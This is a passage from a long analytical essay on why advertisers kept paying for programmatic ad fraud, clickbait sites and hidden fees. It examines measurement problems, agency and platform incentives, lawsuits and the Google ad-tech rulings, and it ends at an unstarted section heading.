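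This explains well why advertisers didn't know what their ads were worth, but less well why they didn't know what they had bought. An advertiser can check what was delivered without measuring its effect on sales. Detecting a loss of one fifth from sales takes a sample of 36 million people, while 1,000 sampled placements are enough to estimate the share of spending that went to clickbait sites. To measure losses to bots and fees, the advertiser needs records.

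### Records that nobody could join up

ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) showed how poor those records were. The accounting firm PwC tried to trace spending from 15 large advertisers, including Unilever, Tesco and HSBC, to 12 well-known British publishers. It observed 267 million impressions between January and March 2020 but could match only 31 million of them, or 12 percent, from buyer to seller. For the matched impressions, publishers received 51 percent of what the advertisers had spent, and 15 percent could not be accounted for between the bidding platforms and the exchanges.

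PwC could not identify what made up the 15 percent, but it listed hidden fees, resale between technology companies, currency conversion and gaps in the data as possible causes. The study did not address fraud, so even after this much effort advertisers learned nothing from it about bots.

Some obstacles were mundane. One company logged the time of an impression as a 13-digit number and another as an ordinary date, and the revenue column had a different name almost everywhere. Others were contractual. Terms on data sharing varied from company to company, some intermediaries didn't know whose permission they needed, and four parties might have to approve the release of a single data set. PwC took more than a year to obtain the data. According to ISBA, the project cost many times what the 15 advertisers had paid for it.

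An advertiser acting alone would have had even less leverage. ISBA found that the buying records held by agencies and bidding platforms were "not always readily available" to the advertisers whose spending they covered. It recommended that each advertiser insist on its own account at the bidding platform and on access to log-level data, and consider contracting directly with the platform. Presumably an agency that buys for several clients through one account can't easily share one client's log without exposing the others' data. The ANA's members met similar obstacles in the United States. PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* describes data access and quality as the "real story" of the 2020 study.

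Marketing Week's *Second programmatic supply chain study reveals ‘big step forward’ in transparency* reports that by the second ISBA study, in 2023, the unknown delta had fallen to 3 percent and the publishers' share had risen to 65 percent. Mi3, a trade publication, attributes better matching to more uniform data, easier access to logs and clearer contracts. Such a large drop in three years shows that advertisers' earlier inability to trace the money was due at least partly to fixable problems with data, log access and contracts.

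Mi3 also reports critics' objection that the companies still could not match 96 percent of impressions from end to end. This is compatible with Marketing Week's report that the number of matched impressions nearly doubled, if that refers to the count rather than the rate. The second study covered 1.3 billion impressions, and twice the first study's 31 million matched impressions is less than 5 percent of that total. If PwC again calculated the unknown delta only on matched impressions, the 3 percent figure covers a small part of the market. Hickman (2023), in *‘Unknown delta’ discovered as programmatic supply chain transparency improves*, adds that the improvement was in the premium exchanges, and that "walled gardens", the closed systems of the largest platforms, remained a barrier.

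### Whether advertisers wanted to know

If advertisers bought ads without measuring their effect only because measurement was hard, they should have started measuring wherever it was easy. *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) tested something close to this with five years of bidding data from the search engine Bing. It looked at ads that a company buys on searches for its own name, which often appear just above a free link to the same website. In March 2013 the business press reported that eBay had run an experiment and found that such ads brought it almost no extra traffic. eBay stopped buying them and saved more than $50 million a year.

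Any company could repeat the test by pausing its ads in the bidding interface, with no programming. Among firms in a position like eBay's, with no competitors regularly advertising on their names, about 11 percent stopped buying these ads in response to the news, and most of the rest kept buying them. Rao and Simonov also looked for the sudden drops and jumps in advertising that an experiment would leave in the data, and found no more of them after the news than before.

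Many firms could have estimated the effect of their ads without a new experiment. Of the 395 that faced little competition, 72 percent had at some point changed their advertising sharply enough to reveal its effect, whether on purpose or because a budget ran out. Rao and Simonov used these changes to estimate the effect of each firm's ads. By the last six months of the data, firms whose own records showed almost no benefit were no more likely to have stopped advertising than firms whose ads worked.

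Some of the inaction may have been sensible. For certain brands, rivals were more likely to advertise on the brand's name when its owner did not, so the owner's ads had some value as a deterrent. Firms that used the ads this way were less likely to stop. Search ads are easier to test than display ads bought at auction, which have a tiny effect per person, so the study can't show that display advertisers could measure their losses. But it is good evidence that many companies would not have measured them even if they could, possibly because the managers who ran the ads had little to gain from finding out.

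Advertisers did learn something when they ran tests. Golden and Horton (2021), in *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors*, report on a company that suspended its Google search ads in randomly selected parts of the United States. It lost customers, but only 63 percent as many as a non-experimental estimate had suggested. Golden and Horton point out that any firm can run such a test if it advertises in enough separate markets and knows where its sales come from. Google, Facebook and Microsoft have offered tools for experiments, usually free, although sometimes only to large advertisers. Yet Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most firms either did not or could not use experiments to measure their ads.

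Advertisers had also heard about the losses in general terms, and from 2020 at the latest, large ones could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. Gordon and colleagues cite a survey in which 69 percent of advertising agency professionals named fraud as the leading threat to digital ad budgets in 2019. A month after the first ISBA study appeared, Tomlinson (2020), who had led the work at PwC, reported in *Programmatic supply chain transparency study* that there had been more than 60 presentations of the study's findings to an estimated 180 companies. According to Marketing Week, some marketers threatened to cut back their automated buying until the supply chain became more accountable.

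Advertisers can fairly reply that knowing the average loss doesn't tell a buyer which purchases to stop. Suppose a company spends $1 million through ten equally large routes and reads that 15 percent typically goes missing. If it cuts every route by 15 percent, it will spend $850,000 and still lose 15 percent of that. If the whole loss arises on two routes, where three quarters of the money disappears, the company could eliminate it by dropping those two and giving up $50,000 of good advertising, but only if it knew which two they were.

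The ISBA study suggests that this is a realistic worry. The unknown delta ranged from 0 to 86 percent across individual supply chains. Each of the 15 participating advertisers received a report on its own chains and could act on it. Everyone else learned only the average and a few hints, such as that publishers received a larger share through private marketplaces (54 percent) than on the open market (49 percent).

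The view that advertisers could not measure the loss is strongest for missing fees and for bots that fool detection software, because advertisers can't find the bad purchases without logs, and often can't even with them. It is much weaker for made-for-advertising sites, which a buyer can find and drop by reviewing the list of sites where its ads ran. ISBA found that agencies' reports and advertisers' monitoring were inconsistent, so some companies would first have had to ask their agency for that list.

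## The view that those who could act did not bear the loss

Even when the advertiser didn't have the list of sites, its agency or bidding platform nearly always did, and could have dropped the worst sites within days. On this view, they left those sites in place because they were spending the advertiser's money and did not bear the loss. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent acts for the principal, knows more about the work than the principal does, and is paid whether or not the work turns out well.

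### Who sees, stops, gains and pays

Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 on impressions that only bots see. At the average rates in the ANA's 2023 study, about $290 goes to intermediaries, mainly bidding platforms and exchanges, and $710 goes to the seller, who in this case runs the bots. The intermediaries keep their fees unless somebody detects the bots and gets the money back.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What a fraudulent impression does to it |
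|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager | Prices, clicks and, on request, sites | The campaign or single sites | Makes the average price look low |
| Finance department | Total spending and total sales | The budget | Wastes the company's money without showing up in the accounts |
| Agency | The bidding platform's reports | Single sites, or the use of a platform | Adds to its commission, if it earns one on spending |
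| Bidding platform | Each bid request, with its price and named site | Its own bids | Earns it a fee |
| Exchange | Each seller's traffic across many buyers | A seller's access to the auctions | Earns it a fee |
| Honest publisher | Its own visitors | Fraud on its own site | Diverts money it might have earned |
| Cheating publisher | The whole scheme | The whole scheme | Earns it most of the price |

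The finance department has the strongest reason to care about fraud but the least information about it. The exchange is in the best position to spot a cheating seller, but it earns a fee on that seller's sales. The fee gives it less reason to tolerate fraud than it might seem, because if the exchange removes a fake impression and the advertiser spends the same money there on a real one, the exchange earns about the same. It loses income only if the advertiser takes the money elsewhere, or if there aren't enough real impressions at the price buyers want to pay.

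Honest publishers lose money and can do little about fraud on other sites. According to Gordon and colleagues, the *Financial Times* did not sell ad space in automated marketplaces, yet it found space on FT.com for sale on 25 exchanges. The fake video space was 30 times the real supply. *The Guardian* bought video ads that intermediaries offered on its site, and 72 percent of them ran elsewhere.

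The ads.txt files that publishers now use against such impersonation date from 2017. Google's support greatly increased their use, but Google did not actively promote the standard until a significant number of publishers had adopted it. The publishers, who were losing money, therefore acted before the company with the most power to enforce the standard. Gordon and colleagues think these files and similar standards have meaningfully reduced the fraud that companies in the supply chain suffer, but they are much less sure that the standards have reduced the fraud that advertisers suffer.

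### Targets and budgets inside the advertiser

The advertiser bears the loss, but the manager who runs its campaigns does not own the money. Chief financial officers often set the marketing budget and review its results. Gordon and colleagues write that many finance executives believe marketing executives should be able to measure the return on advertising. Since the true return is so hard to measure, the manager needs another number to show them, and the price of a thousand impressions (CPM) is always available. The ANA's 2023 study found that advertisers were putting cost before value.

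In a made-up example, a manager has a target of $4 per thousand impressions. Good sites charge $6 and clickbait sites $3, so the manager can hit the target only by buying two thirds of the impressions on clickbait sites. A budget of $400,000 then buys 100 million impressions. If three in four impressions on the good sites are useful, and one in four on the clickbait sites, the company gets about 42 million useful impressions at $9.60 per thousand. If the manager drops the clickbait sites, the same money buys about 67 million impressions. About 50 million of those are useful, which works out to $8 per thousand useful impressions. The company is better off, but the manager has to report that the price rose by half and the volume fell by a third.

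Budgets that must be spent can also discourage managers from cutting waste. If finance takes back whatever is left in December and reduces next year's budget to match, a manager who frees $100,000 by dropping bad sites in November has to find somewhere else to spend it quickly, so it is easier to keep the bad sites. A manager who could carry the money over, or keep part of the saving for another project, would have a reason to look for waste.

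A review can also embarrass the person who orders it. The average participant in the ANA's study had spent roughly $880,000 on made-for-advertising sites in five months. A manager who discovers this can save money in future, but may have to admit to having approved the spending. A newly hired manager can blame a predecessor, so one would expect more reviews after a change of manager.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that managers may hire outside consultants partly to shift blame for poor or unmeasurable results. Managers may also favour retargeting, which shows ads to people who have already visited the company's website. Many of these people would have bought anyway, so a simple comparison makes the ads look effective.

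Gordon and colleagues offer these as plausible mechanisms but have little data on how common they are. They cite a survey published in 2019 in which 95 percent of marketing executives said digital media had to become more reliable, while 21 percent said they had cut spending because of inaccurate, questionable or false reporting. Complaining does a manager no harm, but cutting spending may shrink the manager's own department. The gap between the two figures also fits the view that advertisers didn't know which purchases to cut.

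### What the agency earns

An agency that earns a percentage of its client's spending can lose money by finding waste. At the traditional 15 percent commission, an agency that persuades a client to cut $880,000 of bad placements gives up $132,000. If the client moves the money to better sites, the agency loses only the time it spent looking. The agency therefore stands to lose more from a report that makes the client doubt automated buying altogether than from one that recommends different sites.

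Gordon and colleagues warn that agencies may misreport the extent of fraud for this reason. Many advertisers also ask their digital agencies to evaluate the agencies' own performance. Some agencies have another conflict of interest because they receive rebates from sellers of ad space.

A fixed fee removes the agency's reward for spending more of the client's money, but the agency then pays for every hour it spends checking sites from its own margin. The client's purchasing department can make this worse by holding a reverse auction, in which agencies compete to offer the lowest fee. The winner may then provide poorer service, and site checks are easy to skip because the client is unlikely to notice.

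Advertisers could bring the work in-house, and many did. An ANA survey that Gordon and colleagues cite found that 78 percent of large advertisers had an in-house agency in 2018, up from 42 percent in 2008. But 90 percent of those with an in-house agency still used outside ones, and companies also bring work in-house for other reasons, such as having their own creative staff. An in-house buyer may still have a CPM target.

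### Why a platform can earn more by missing fraud

Wilbur and Zhu showed that lower bids don't always cancel out what a platform gains from fake clicks. In their model, a search engine with no competitors auctions an ad slot to two advertisers and also places ads on outside websites. The winner pays the loser's bid for each click and can set a maximum number of clicks, after which the loser takes over the slot. Both advertisers know how many real clicks to expect and how likely each level of fraud is, but not how much fraud will actually occur.

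Suppose the slot brings 80 real clicks a month, worth $1 each to the weaker bidder and $3 each to the stronger one. Without fraud, the search engine collects $80, or $1 a click.

Now suppose that in half of all months there are also 80 fake clicks. If the weaker bidder won and paid for every click, it would buy an average of 120 clicks a month to get $80 worth of customers, so it could bid at most 67 cents per click. It does better by setting a cap of 80 clicks a month. It would then get all 80 customers in a clean month, but only 40 in a bad month, because its budget would run out halfway. That is an average of 60 customers for 80 paid clicks, so it can bid 75 cents.

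The stronger bidder wins and pays that price. It sets no cap, because even in a bad month the average click is worth $1.50 to it. It pays $60 in a clean month and $120 in a bad one, or $90 on average. The search engine therefore collects $10 a month more than it would without fraud, even though the bid that sets the price has fallen by a quarter. The stronger bidder's profit falls from $160 to $150.

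The search engine gains from fraud only because one bidder values the slot far more than the other. Wilbur and Zhu therefore conclude that a profit-maximizing search engine might fight fraud as hard as it can in auctions for generic search terms, but less hard in auctions for brand names. An ordinary display auction with many similar bidders is probably closer to the generic case, so the model gives little reason to suspect that exchanges welcome bots.

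Fraud can also raise a search engine's revenue while lowering its profit. In the example, the stronger bidder pays an average of $30 a month for fake clicks. If those clicks came from outside websites, and the search engine passed on two thirds of the money, it would pay the cheats $20 to raise its revenue by $10, so it would have done better to catch them. The engine has more reason to tolerate fake clicks when a rival makes them on the search page itself to exhaust a competitor's budget, because the engine then keeps all the money. But Wilbur and Zhu find that even this kind of fraud can lower the engine's revenue, because it makes advertisers bid less.

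### Reputation and competition between platforms

A platform that lets fraud through may lose its customers. In *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008), this long-term damage deters a search engine from undercounting invalid clicks. Better filtering benefits the search engine, its publishers and its advertisers, so the search engine has a reason to invest in it. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the network also fights fraud, but only as far as doing so serves its own profit.

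CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Search Engines, Ad Networks, and Fraud* argues that Google seemed to have fraud under control, since advertisers pay for performance and kept flocking to it. The chapter also cites Google's 2008 claim that it later reclassified fewer than 0.02 percent of clicks as invalid and credited advertisers for them.

Neither fact is strong evidence that the platform has little fraud. Refund rates would be low if the filter caught nearly all fraud before billing, but also if the company rarely checked again afterwards. And advertisers who can't measure their returns may keep coming to a platform even if fraud is common there.

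Wilbur and Zhu doubt that competition would solve the problem. A search engine can't prove how hard it fights fraud without publishing its methods, which would help the fraudsters. And since each search engine reaches different people, an advertiser that makes a profit per click will probably buy from all of them, though it may bid less on some. A dishonest engine would therefore keep the customer at a lower price. Strict filtering may even put a platform at a disadvantage, because a manager with a target for cost per thousand impressions will see only that the platform's impressions cost more.

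Reputation probably works best against fraud that outsiders can expose, because the platform can't know in advance who will be looking.

### Fake engagement in ad networks' own code

In the cases so far, the platform has only failed to stop someone else's fraud. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found ad networks that produced false engagement themselves. An ad network places ads in many apps and supplies the software that app makers add to their apps to show them. The same software determines what counts as a click and reports it for billing.

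The researchers studied full-screen ads that appear when a user opens an app on an Android phone in China. Some of these ads open the advertiser's page or app when the user shakes the phone. In a popular Wi-Fi app that used Baidu's ad software, the ads triggered while the phone was lying still on a table. The software got its thresholds for a shake from the ad network's servers or from defaults in its code, and they were far below those in an industry standard. An ordinary hand movement could therefore count as interest in the ad.

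Wu and colleagues ran 31,823 apps for 24 hours each. Depending on the app store, between 1.7 and 5.0 percent of the apps opened ads without anyone deliberately touching the ad or shaking the device. Three security experts then analyzed the code of 100 randomly chosen flagged apps. In all 100, the responsible code belonged to an ad network whose documentation did not indicate that app makers could change the settings.

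An advertiser would have found it hard to catch this by testing. On apps with confirmed complaints, six common phone emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer) showed the ads in 0 to 26 percent of launches, while a real phone showed them every time. The motion readings usually stay on the phone, so the advertiser can't check afterwards whether anyone shook it. Only the network both set the threshold and profited when it was too low.

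One large advertiser did notice, because its conversion figures were badly inconsistent. It worked with the researchers, and two leading ad networks admitted the behaviour. One returned 4 million yuan (about $600,000), 18 percent of the fees the advertiser had paid it in that period. Refunding one customer does little to deter a network unless it also loses future business, since most customers will never find out.

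The study covers one type of ad in one country, and it measures the share of apps affected, not the share of money lost. But it is the most direct evidence for this view, because the experts traced the fault to the party that controlled the count.

Other advertisers' reactions fit the view less well. The researchers reported the problem to the security teams of affected companies. PDD, which owns the shopping app Pinduoduo, said it had put defences in place, while the video company Kuaishou replied that the impact was within an acceptable range. Kuaishou seems to have paid for false engagement and tolerated it after learning of it, although a security team presumably doesn't pay for the ads.

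### Who polices affiliates best

Affiliate marketing makes it possible to compare people who do the same job under different incentives. A merchant pays websites, called affiliates, a commission when someone they refer buys something. A rogue affiliate claims commissions on sales it had nothing to do with. Edelman and Brandi report in *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud* that rogue affiliates are among the highest earners in some merchants' programs, while other merchants of similar size have little or no fraud.

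The merchants also differ in who enforces the rules. Some hire outside specialists, some leave it to the affiliate network's staff, and others use their own employees. *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2014) found that outside specialists were best at excluding affiliates that clearly broke the rules. In-house staff were better at identifying and excluding "borderline" affiliates, whose practices still hurt the merchant.

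Edelman and Brandi attribute the specialists' success to their expertise and the employees' success to better incentives. A specialist who misses a blatant violation looks incompetent, but nobody is likely to complain about a borderline affiliate that appears to bring in sales. An employee has more reason to care about the merchant's actual profit.

The merchants in Edelman and Brandi's study chose their own arrangements, so those that used their own staff may have been more careful in other ways. Clickbait sites are also only roughly comparable to borderline affiliates. Still, the result suggests that advertisers should let specialists look for bots and have their own staff judge which sites are worth paying for.

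Even merchants who bear the loss themselves sometimes don't check for it. In *Reactivation Violations by Wildfire Shopping Extensions*, Edelman notes that merchants in several affiliate programs could filter their transactions to avoid paying two commissions on the same purchase, but he sees little evidence that they do.

### Refunds and lawsuits

When a platform catches fraud after billing, it can take the money back from the publisher, but the advertiser does not necessarily get it. AdTrader, an advertising company, sued Google in 2017, and the evidence included internal Google communications. According to Gordon and colleagues, these indicated that Google had recalled money from fraudulent publishers but had no system for returning it to the advertisers. Google's contracts did not require it to offer refunds.

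These were documents in a dispute, not findings by a court. If they described the practice correctly, Google had a reason to detect fraud late, since it could recover the publisher's share without paying it out again. An advertiser that didn't know Google had recovered the money could hardly ask for it back.

Advertisers can demand refunds, but they have to bring evidence, and the sums are often too small to justify the effort. Suppose a platform overcharges 100,000 companies by $500 each. Together they have lost $50 million, but no company would hire a lawyer to recover $500. A class action lets a few of them sue on behalf of all. In 2006, Google settled a class action over click fraud, *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, for $90 million.

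In *DZ Reserve v. Meta*, advertisers apply the same idea to audience figures. They accuse Meta of inflating "Potential Reach", its estimate of how many people an ad could reach, by counting accounts as if each were a different person. They argue that this led them to pay more for ads. In March 2024 a federal appeals court allowed them to seek damages as a class, and in January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal. Neither decision settled whether Meta had misled anyone. The case began in 2018, so even a successful class action is a slow way to make a platform bear a loss.

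### The comparison with payment cards

If fraud persists because those who could prevent it don't bear the loss, it should be rarer where law and contract assign the loss to them. Payment cards come close to this. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks' rules divide the rest between banks and merchants. Since 2015, losses from counterfeit cards used in shops have generally fallen on whichever side had not adopted chip technology, which gave merchants a reason to buy new terminals. *No Please, After You*, a study of affiliate fraud, cites research by Peacock and Friedman that also found that cardholders bear very little of the risk.

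The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, estimated that card fraud worldwide came to about $34 billion in 2023, or between 6 and 7 cents per $100 spent. Invalid traffic in the ANA's 2023 study came to about 50 cents per $100, seven or eight times as much, but in the ANA's 2026 benchmark it was 10 cents, not far above the rate for cards.

The two rates don't measure the same thing. Cardholders report fraud when they see a charge from a shop they have never visited, but an advertiser can't look through 1.7 billion impressions and recognise the ones no human saw. The card figure therefore includes fraud that got past every filter, while the advertising figure omits any bots the software missed. Made-for-advertising sites, which took about $10 of every $100 in the ANA's study, have no close equivalent in card fraud, because the advertiser got the impressions it ordered but they were of poor quality.

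Card payments also differ from automated ad buying in ways unrelated to who pays for fraud. A bank knows its customer and can block a card within seconds, while an ad may pass through several resellers who have never dealt with the advertiser. The incentives in card payments are also far from perfect, because the bank that approves a fraudulent online purchase often leaves the merchant to pay for it.

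Applying the card rules to advertising would be risky, because an exchange that had to refund every fake impression it detected could save money by detecting fewer. A bank can't reduce its fraud bill this way, because cardholders will report false charges even if the bank misses them. Making the exchange pay could reduce fraud only if someone outside the exchange counted the fake impressions, at least on a sample.

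## The view that advertisers needed the reach

An advertiser might know how much it is losing and have every reason to stop, but keep buying because it sees no other way to show its ads so often. Augustine Fou, a consultant who investigates ad fraud, takes this idea the furthest. He argues in an interview for MarTech's *Is there any incentive to crack down on programmatic ad fraud?* that large advertisers want hundreds of billions of impressions and that nobody can sell them that many without fraud. He says most people visit the same few sites. The thousands of other, smaller sites have too few human visitors to fill the orders, so bots load the pages instead.

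Fou builds fraud-detection software himself, so he has some interest in the problem looking large. But his argument can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### Are there enough people?

The average participant in the ANA's 2023 study bought 1.7 billion impressions in five months, or fewer than six for each of the roughly 300 million internet users in the United States. Fou's claim becomes plausible for an advertiser that wants 300 billion a year, or nearly three ads a day for each of those users, but few advertisers can want anywhere near that many.

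It is fairer to compare his numbers with the whole market. At a third of a cent per impression, the $88 billion that advertisers spent on the open web in 2022 would have bought about 25 trillion impressions. That is about 14 a day for each of the world's five billion or so internet users, and one cluttered page can show that many. If all the ads had gone to the richest billion people, each would have been shown about 70 a day, which is a lot but not impossible. The real number of impressions was lower, because video and television ads cost far more than a third of a cent.

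So volume alone doesn't prove fraud. The ANA's participants also didn't depend on small sites for most of their volume. If they had kept only the top 3,000 sites, the average participant would have lost about a seventh of its impressions.

Fou would reply that the fraud exists and the software misses it. His example is Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today*, which for nine months gave buyers the wrong site names for billions of ads. More than a dozen ad technology companies failed to notice, although they had the information they needed. Fou thinks it was a mistake, because Gannett mislabelled local sites as national and national sites as local, while a cheat would always have claimed the more valuable name. He asks how companies that missed an honest mistake would catch a deliberate lie. That's a fair question, but Gannett's readers were real, so the case can't be used to estimate how many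 impressions are fake.

### Reach is not the same as volume

Reach is the number of people who see an ad at least once. The number of impressions is the reach multiplied by the average number of times each of them sees it, so an advertiser can buy many more impressions without reaching many more people.

Fou's own premise suggests that this is what happens on small sites. If most people keep returning to a few sites, an advertiser can find them there, and it needs the small sites only to show them the ad again. The ANA (2023) likewise claims that a few hundred websites are enough to reach a high percentage of a target audience. It gives no figures, but the claim is easy to believe. Suppose each site attracts a share r of the audience, independently of the others. Then n sites together reach

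1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of the audience. If each site attracts 1 percent, 300 sites reach 95 percent, and the remaining 43,700 sites of an average campaign can add at most 5 percentage points.

People who read one news site tend to read others, so real audiences overlap more than this, and 300 sites would reach fewer than 95 percent. Some groups, such as speakers of a minority language, may be hard to find on any large site. The ANA also warns advertisers not to disadvantage small and minority-owned companies when they cut their lists. But for most consumer brands, the many small sites seem to be a cheap way to buy volume.

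### Did the clickbait sites do their job?

Made-for-advertising sites have mostly human visitors, so the shortage of people that Fou describes can't explain why advertisers bought space on them. Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* (2024) suggests that the sites delivered what advertisers wanted from their campaigns, some combination of performance and reach. Lists of these sites exist, so buyers can identify them, yet the bidding software kept buying. Forrester concedes that the software may have been pursuing the wrong targets, but thinks this less likely.

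The fact that the software kept buying is weak evidence that the ads paid off, because clicks and last-view credit can favour bad sites. It would be strong evidence if the campaigns had been set to maximise the right measure.

It's also doubtful that these sites reach many new people. Forrester notes that paid links from companies such as Taboola and Outbrain supply poor-quality traffic. Those links often appear beneath articles on ordinary news sites, where advertisers could already have reached the readers who click them.

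The advertisers in Forrester's main example didn't knowingly trade quality for reach. *Forbes* ran a second version of its website, at www3.forbes.com, where a 700-word article could become 34 slides with ads. Five advertisers that thought they were buying space on the normal site found that 10 to 28 percent of their *Forbes* impressions since 2022 had appeared on the second version. *Forbes* shut it down after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

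### Who loses by holding back?

Another version of the argument is that advertisers would all be better off if they all stopped buying junk, but any that stopped first would lose out. In The Media Leader's *How we can consign most ad fraud to the history books*, Robert Webster, a marketing consultant, compares automated advertising to a common pasture or a public park, where each company gains a little by letting some pollution through and everyone shares the damage.

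A game with two advertisers shows when this is right. Each has $1.2 million. It can buy broadly, at $4 per thousand impressions, or only on sites that it has checked, at $6. Suppose 75 percent of impressions on checked sites have a real viewer, and 50 percent of the others do. Each advertiser that buys broadly also lowers both percentages by five points, for itself and for its rival, because its money keeps fake sites in business and some of them pass themselves off as good ones. The results for one advertiser, in millions of impressions, are these:

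| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Counted impressions | Impressions with a real viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Checked | 200 | 150 |
| Checked | Broad | 200 | 140 |
| Broad | Checked | 300 | 135 |
| Broad | Broad | 300 | 120 |

If companies judge success by counted impressions, both advertisers will buy broadly, because doing so brings each of them 300 million impressions instead of 200 million, whatever the other does. Each will then get 120 million real viewings, when it could have had 150 million if both had held back, yet both will report success by their own measure. A target for cost per thousand impressions creates the same problem inside a single firm.

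If the company judges success by real viewers, it should buy on checked sites even if its rival never does, because it would reach 140 million real viewers instead of 120 million. It would still prefer that its rival switch too.

A true tragedy of the commons occurs only if cheap supply is good enough to tempt an advertiser that counts only real viewers, yet bad enough that both advertisers end up worse off when both buy it. With these prices, that happens only if the share of real viewers in broad buying, before the damage, is between about 57 and 60 percent. At 58 percent, an advertiser that buys broadly gets 159 million real viewings instead of 150 million if its rival holds back, and 144 million instead of 140 million if its rival buys broadly too. Both therefore buy broadly and get 144 million each, when they would have got 150 million each by holding back. The range is wider if each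 buyer does more damage to the other, but nobody has measured that damage.

Higher prices could also undo the gains from restraint. Good sites have limited space, so the price will rise if both advertisers move to them. At $6.67 per thousand, an advertiser on checked sites gets 135 million real viewings, no more than it would get by going back to broad buying. I think the best form of Fou's argument is that any one advertiser can stop buying junk space, but there may not be enough good space at today's prices for all of them to do so.

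Webster's comparison fits the sellers better than the buyers. He writes that exchanges and publishers did not believe buyers would pay them more for removing fraud. An exchange that removed fraud alone would lose fees immediately, while the whole market would share the better reputation. One exchange, AppNexus, nevertheless announced in 2015 that it had removed around 40 percent of its ad space over concerns about fraud.

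### What careful buyers paid

The ANA's benchmark for the second quarter of 2026 allows a rough test of the game. It compares CPM, the price of a thousand impressions, with TrueCPM, the price of a thousand that were measurable, viewable, free of detected fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. According to the ANA, the lower-performing half of advertisers paid a lower CPM than the higher-performing half ($6.55 against $7.90) but a higher TrueCPM ($13.80 against $11.94).

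With $1 million, a lower performer therefore got about 153 million impressions, of which 72 million met the standard. A higher performer got only 127 million, but 84 million of them met it. A manager who counts impressions would prefer the lower performer's result, even though it probably reached fewer viewers. The higher performers also used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps, so on these figures an advertiser could benefit from being more selective even if others were not.

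The pattern is less consistent when the neighbouring quarters are included. The first-quarter figures come from the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*.

| Quarter of 2026 | CPM, higher and lower half | TrueCPM, higher and lower half | Sites and apps, higher and lower half |
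|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.45 and $7.40 | $7.46 and $19.04 | 32,998 and 67,049 |
| Second | $7.90 and $6.55 | $11.94 and $13.80 | About 19,000 fewer for the higher half |
| Third | $9.12 and $6.75 | A gap of $1.06 | 63,420 and 37,653 |

In the first quarter there was no trade-off, because the higher performers paid less by both measures. In the third quarter they bought on far more sites than the lower performers, which counts against the advice to buy on fewer. Digiday's wording suggests that they also paid $1.06 more per thousand good impressions. The shares of spending suggest the opposite, since 53.2 percent of the higher performers' money reached such impressions, against 29.6 percent of the lower performers'.

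These comparisons can't show that careful buying caused the better results. The ANA sorts advertisers into halves by the share of their spending that reaches good impressions, so the higher half necessarily does better on that measure and very likely does better on TrueCPM too. The halves may also buy different mixes of internet television and web ads. Internet television cost about $20 per thousand impressions in the third quarter, far more than the average for either half, so a difference in mix could change every figure in the table.

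Part of the gap may come from measurement. In the second quarter, the lower half spent 22.7 percent of its money on impressions that nobody could measure, and the higher half spent 10.4 percent. If people saw all of those ads, the difference in well-spent money between the halves would shrink from 21 percentage points to 9. Neither CPM nor TrueCPM measures sales, so an advertiser could have an excellent TrueCPM and still show its ads to people who will never buy anything.

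### What the Google ruling found about advertisers

Advertisers may also have put up with losses because a few large platforms control access to the audience. Webster estimates that "walled gardens" take at least 80 percent of digital marketing, and he interprets this as advertisers choosing to leave the open web. It could equally mean that they have no other way to reach their audience.

A US court considered part of this question in its April 2025 ruling against Google's ad exchange and publisher ad server. The court rejected a third claim, that Google had monopolized advertiser ad networks, which gather ad space from many publishers and match it with advertisers. According to the opinion in *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*, the plaintiffs had failed to prove that such networks for open-web display ads were a separate market. Google had argued that advertisers move money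 between channels and formats.

So the court found neither that advertisers were trapped nor that they had good substitutes for Google. A plaintiff can fail to prove the boundaries of a market even if customers would find it difficult to leave.

The latest decision, unsealed on 16 September 2026, also deals mainly with publishers. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that Google may keep its exchange but must change its conduct for six years. It can no longer make publishers use its exchange and ad server together, and publishers may again set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that this last change alone would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent. By that estimate, publishers had been losing $3.40 on every $100 of advertising to a lack of competition.

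Advertisers get less from the decision. The court imposed nothing on DV360, the buying tool that many large advertisers use. It did limit AdWords, Google's more popular buying tool, which may not steer bids to Google's own exchange and ad server unless advertisers instruct it to do so to meet their return-on-investment goals, according to Montoya (2026) in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Google plans to appeal the liability finding, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over* reports that in mid-November the two sides were still working through the final judgment.

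Google's power can help explain why fees stayed high. It is a poor explanation for ads on clickbait sites, because an advertiser can exclude a site from its campaign without leaving Google.

### Advertisers who left and came back

Large advertisers have stopped advertising on the biggest platforms, but because of offensive content rather than fraud. In March 2017, many well-known brands pulled their ads from YouTube after learning that the ads had run beside extremist videos. Procter & Gamble returned in April 2018. AT&T returned in January 2019, then left again the next month because of predatory comments beneath videos of children.

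In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies paused their ads on Facebook to protest against hate speech. Facebook's revenue was still 22 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, because millions of smaller advertisers stayed. Many of the companies had planned to leave for only a month. Unilever stayed away in the United States until January 2021.

These returns suggest that big brands valued the audience and could not easily replace it, although some may have returned because they had made their point. Brands that needed a platform did not necessarily need all of its ad space. When Procter & Gamble went back to YouTube, it advertised only on channels it had reviewed and approved.

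## What happened when advertisers did act

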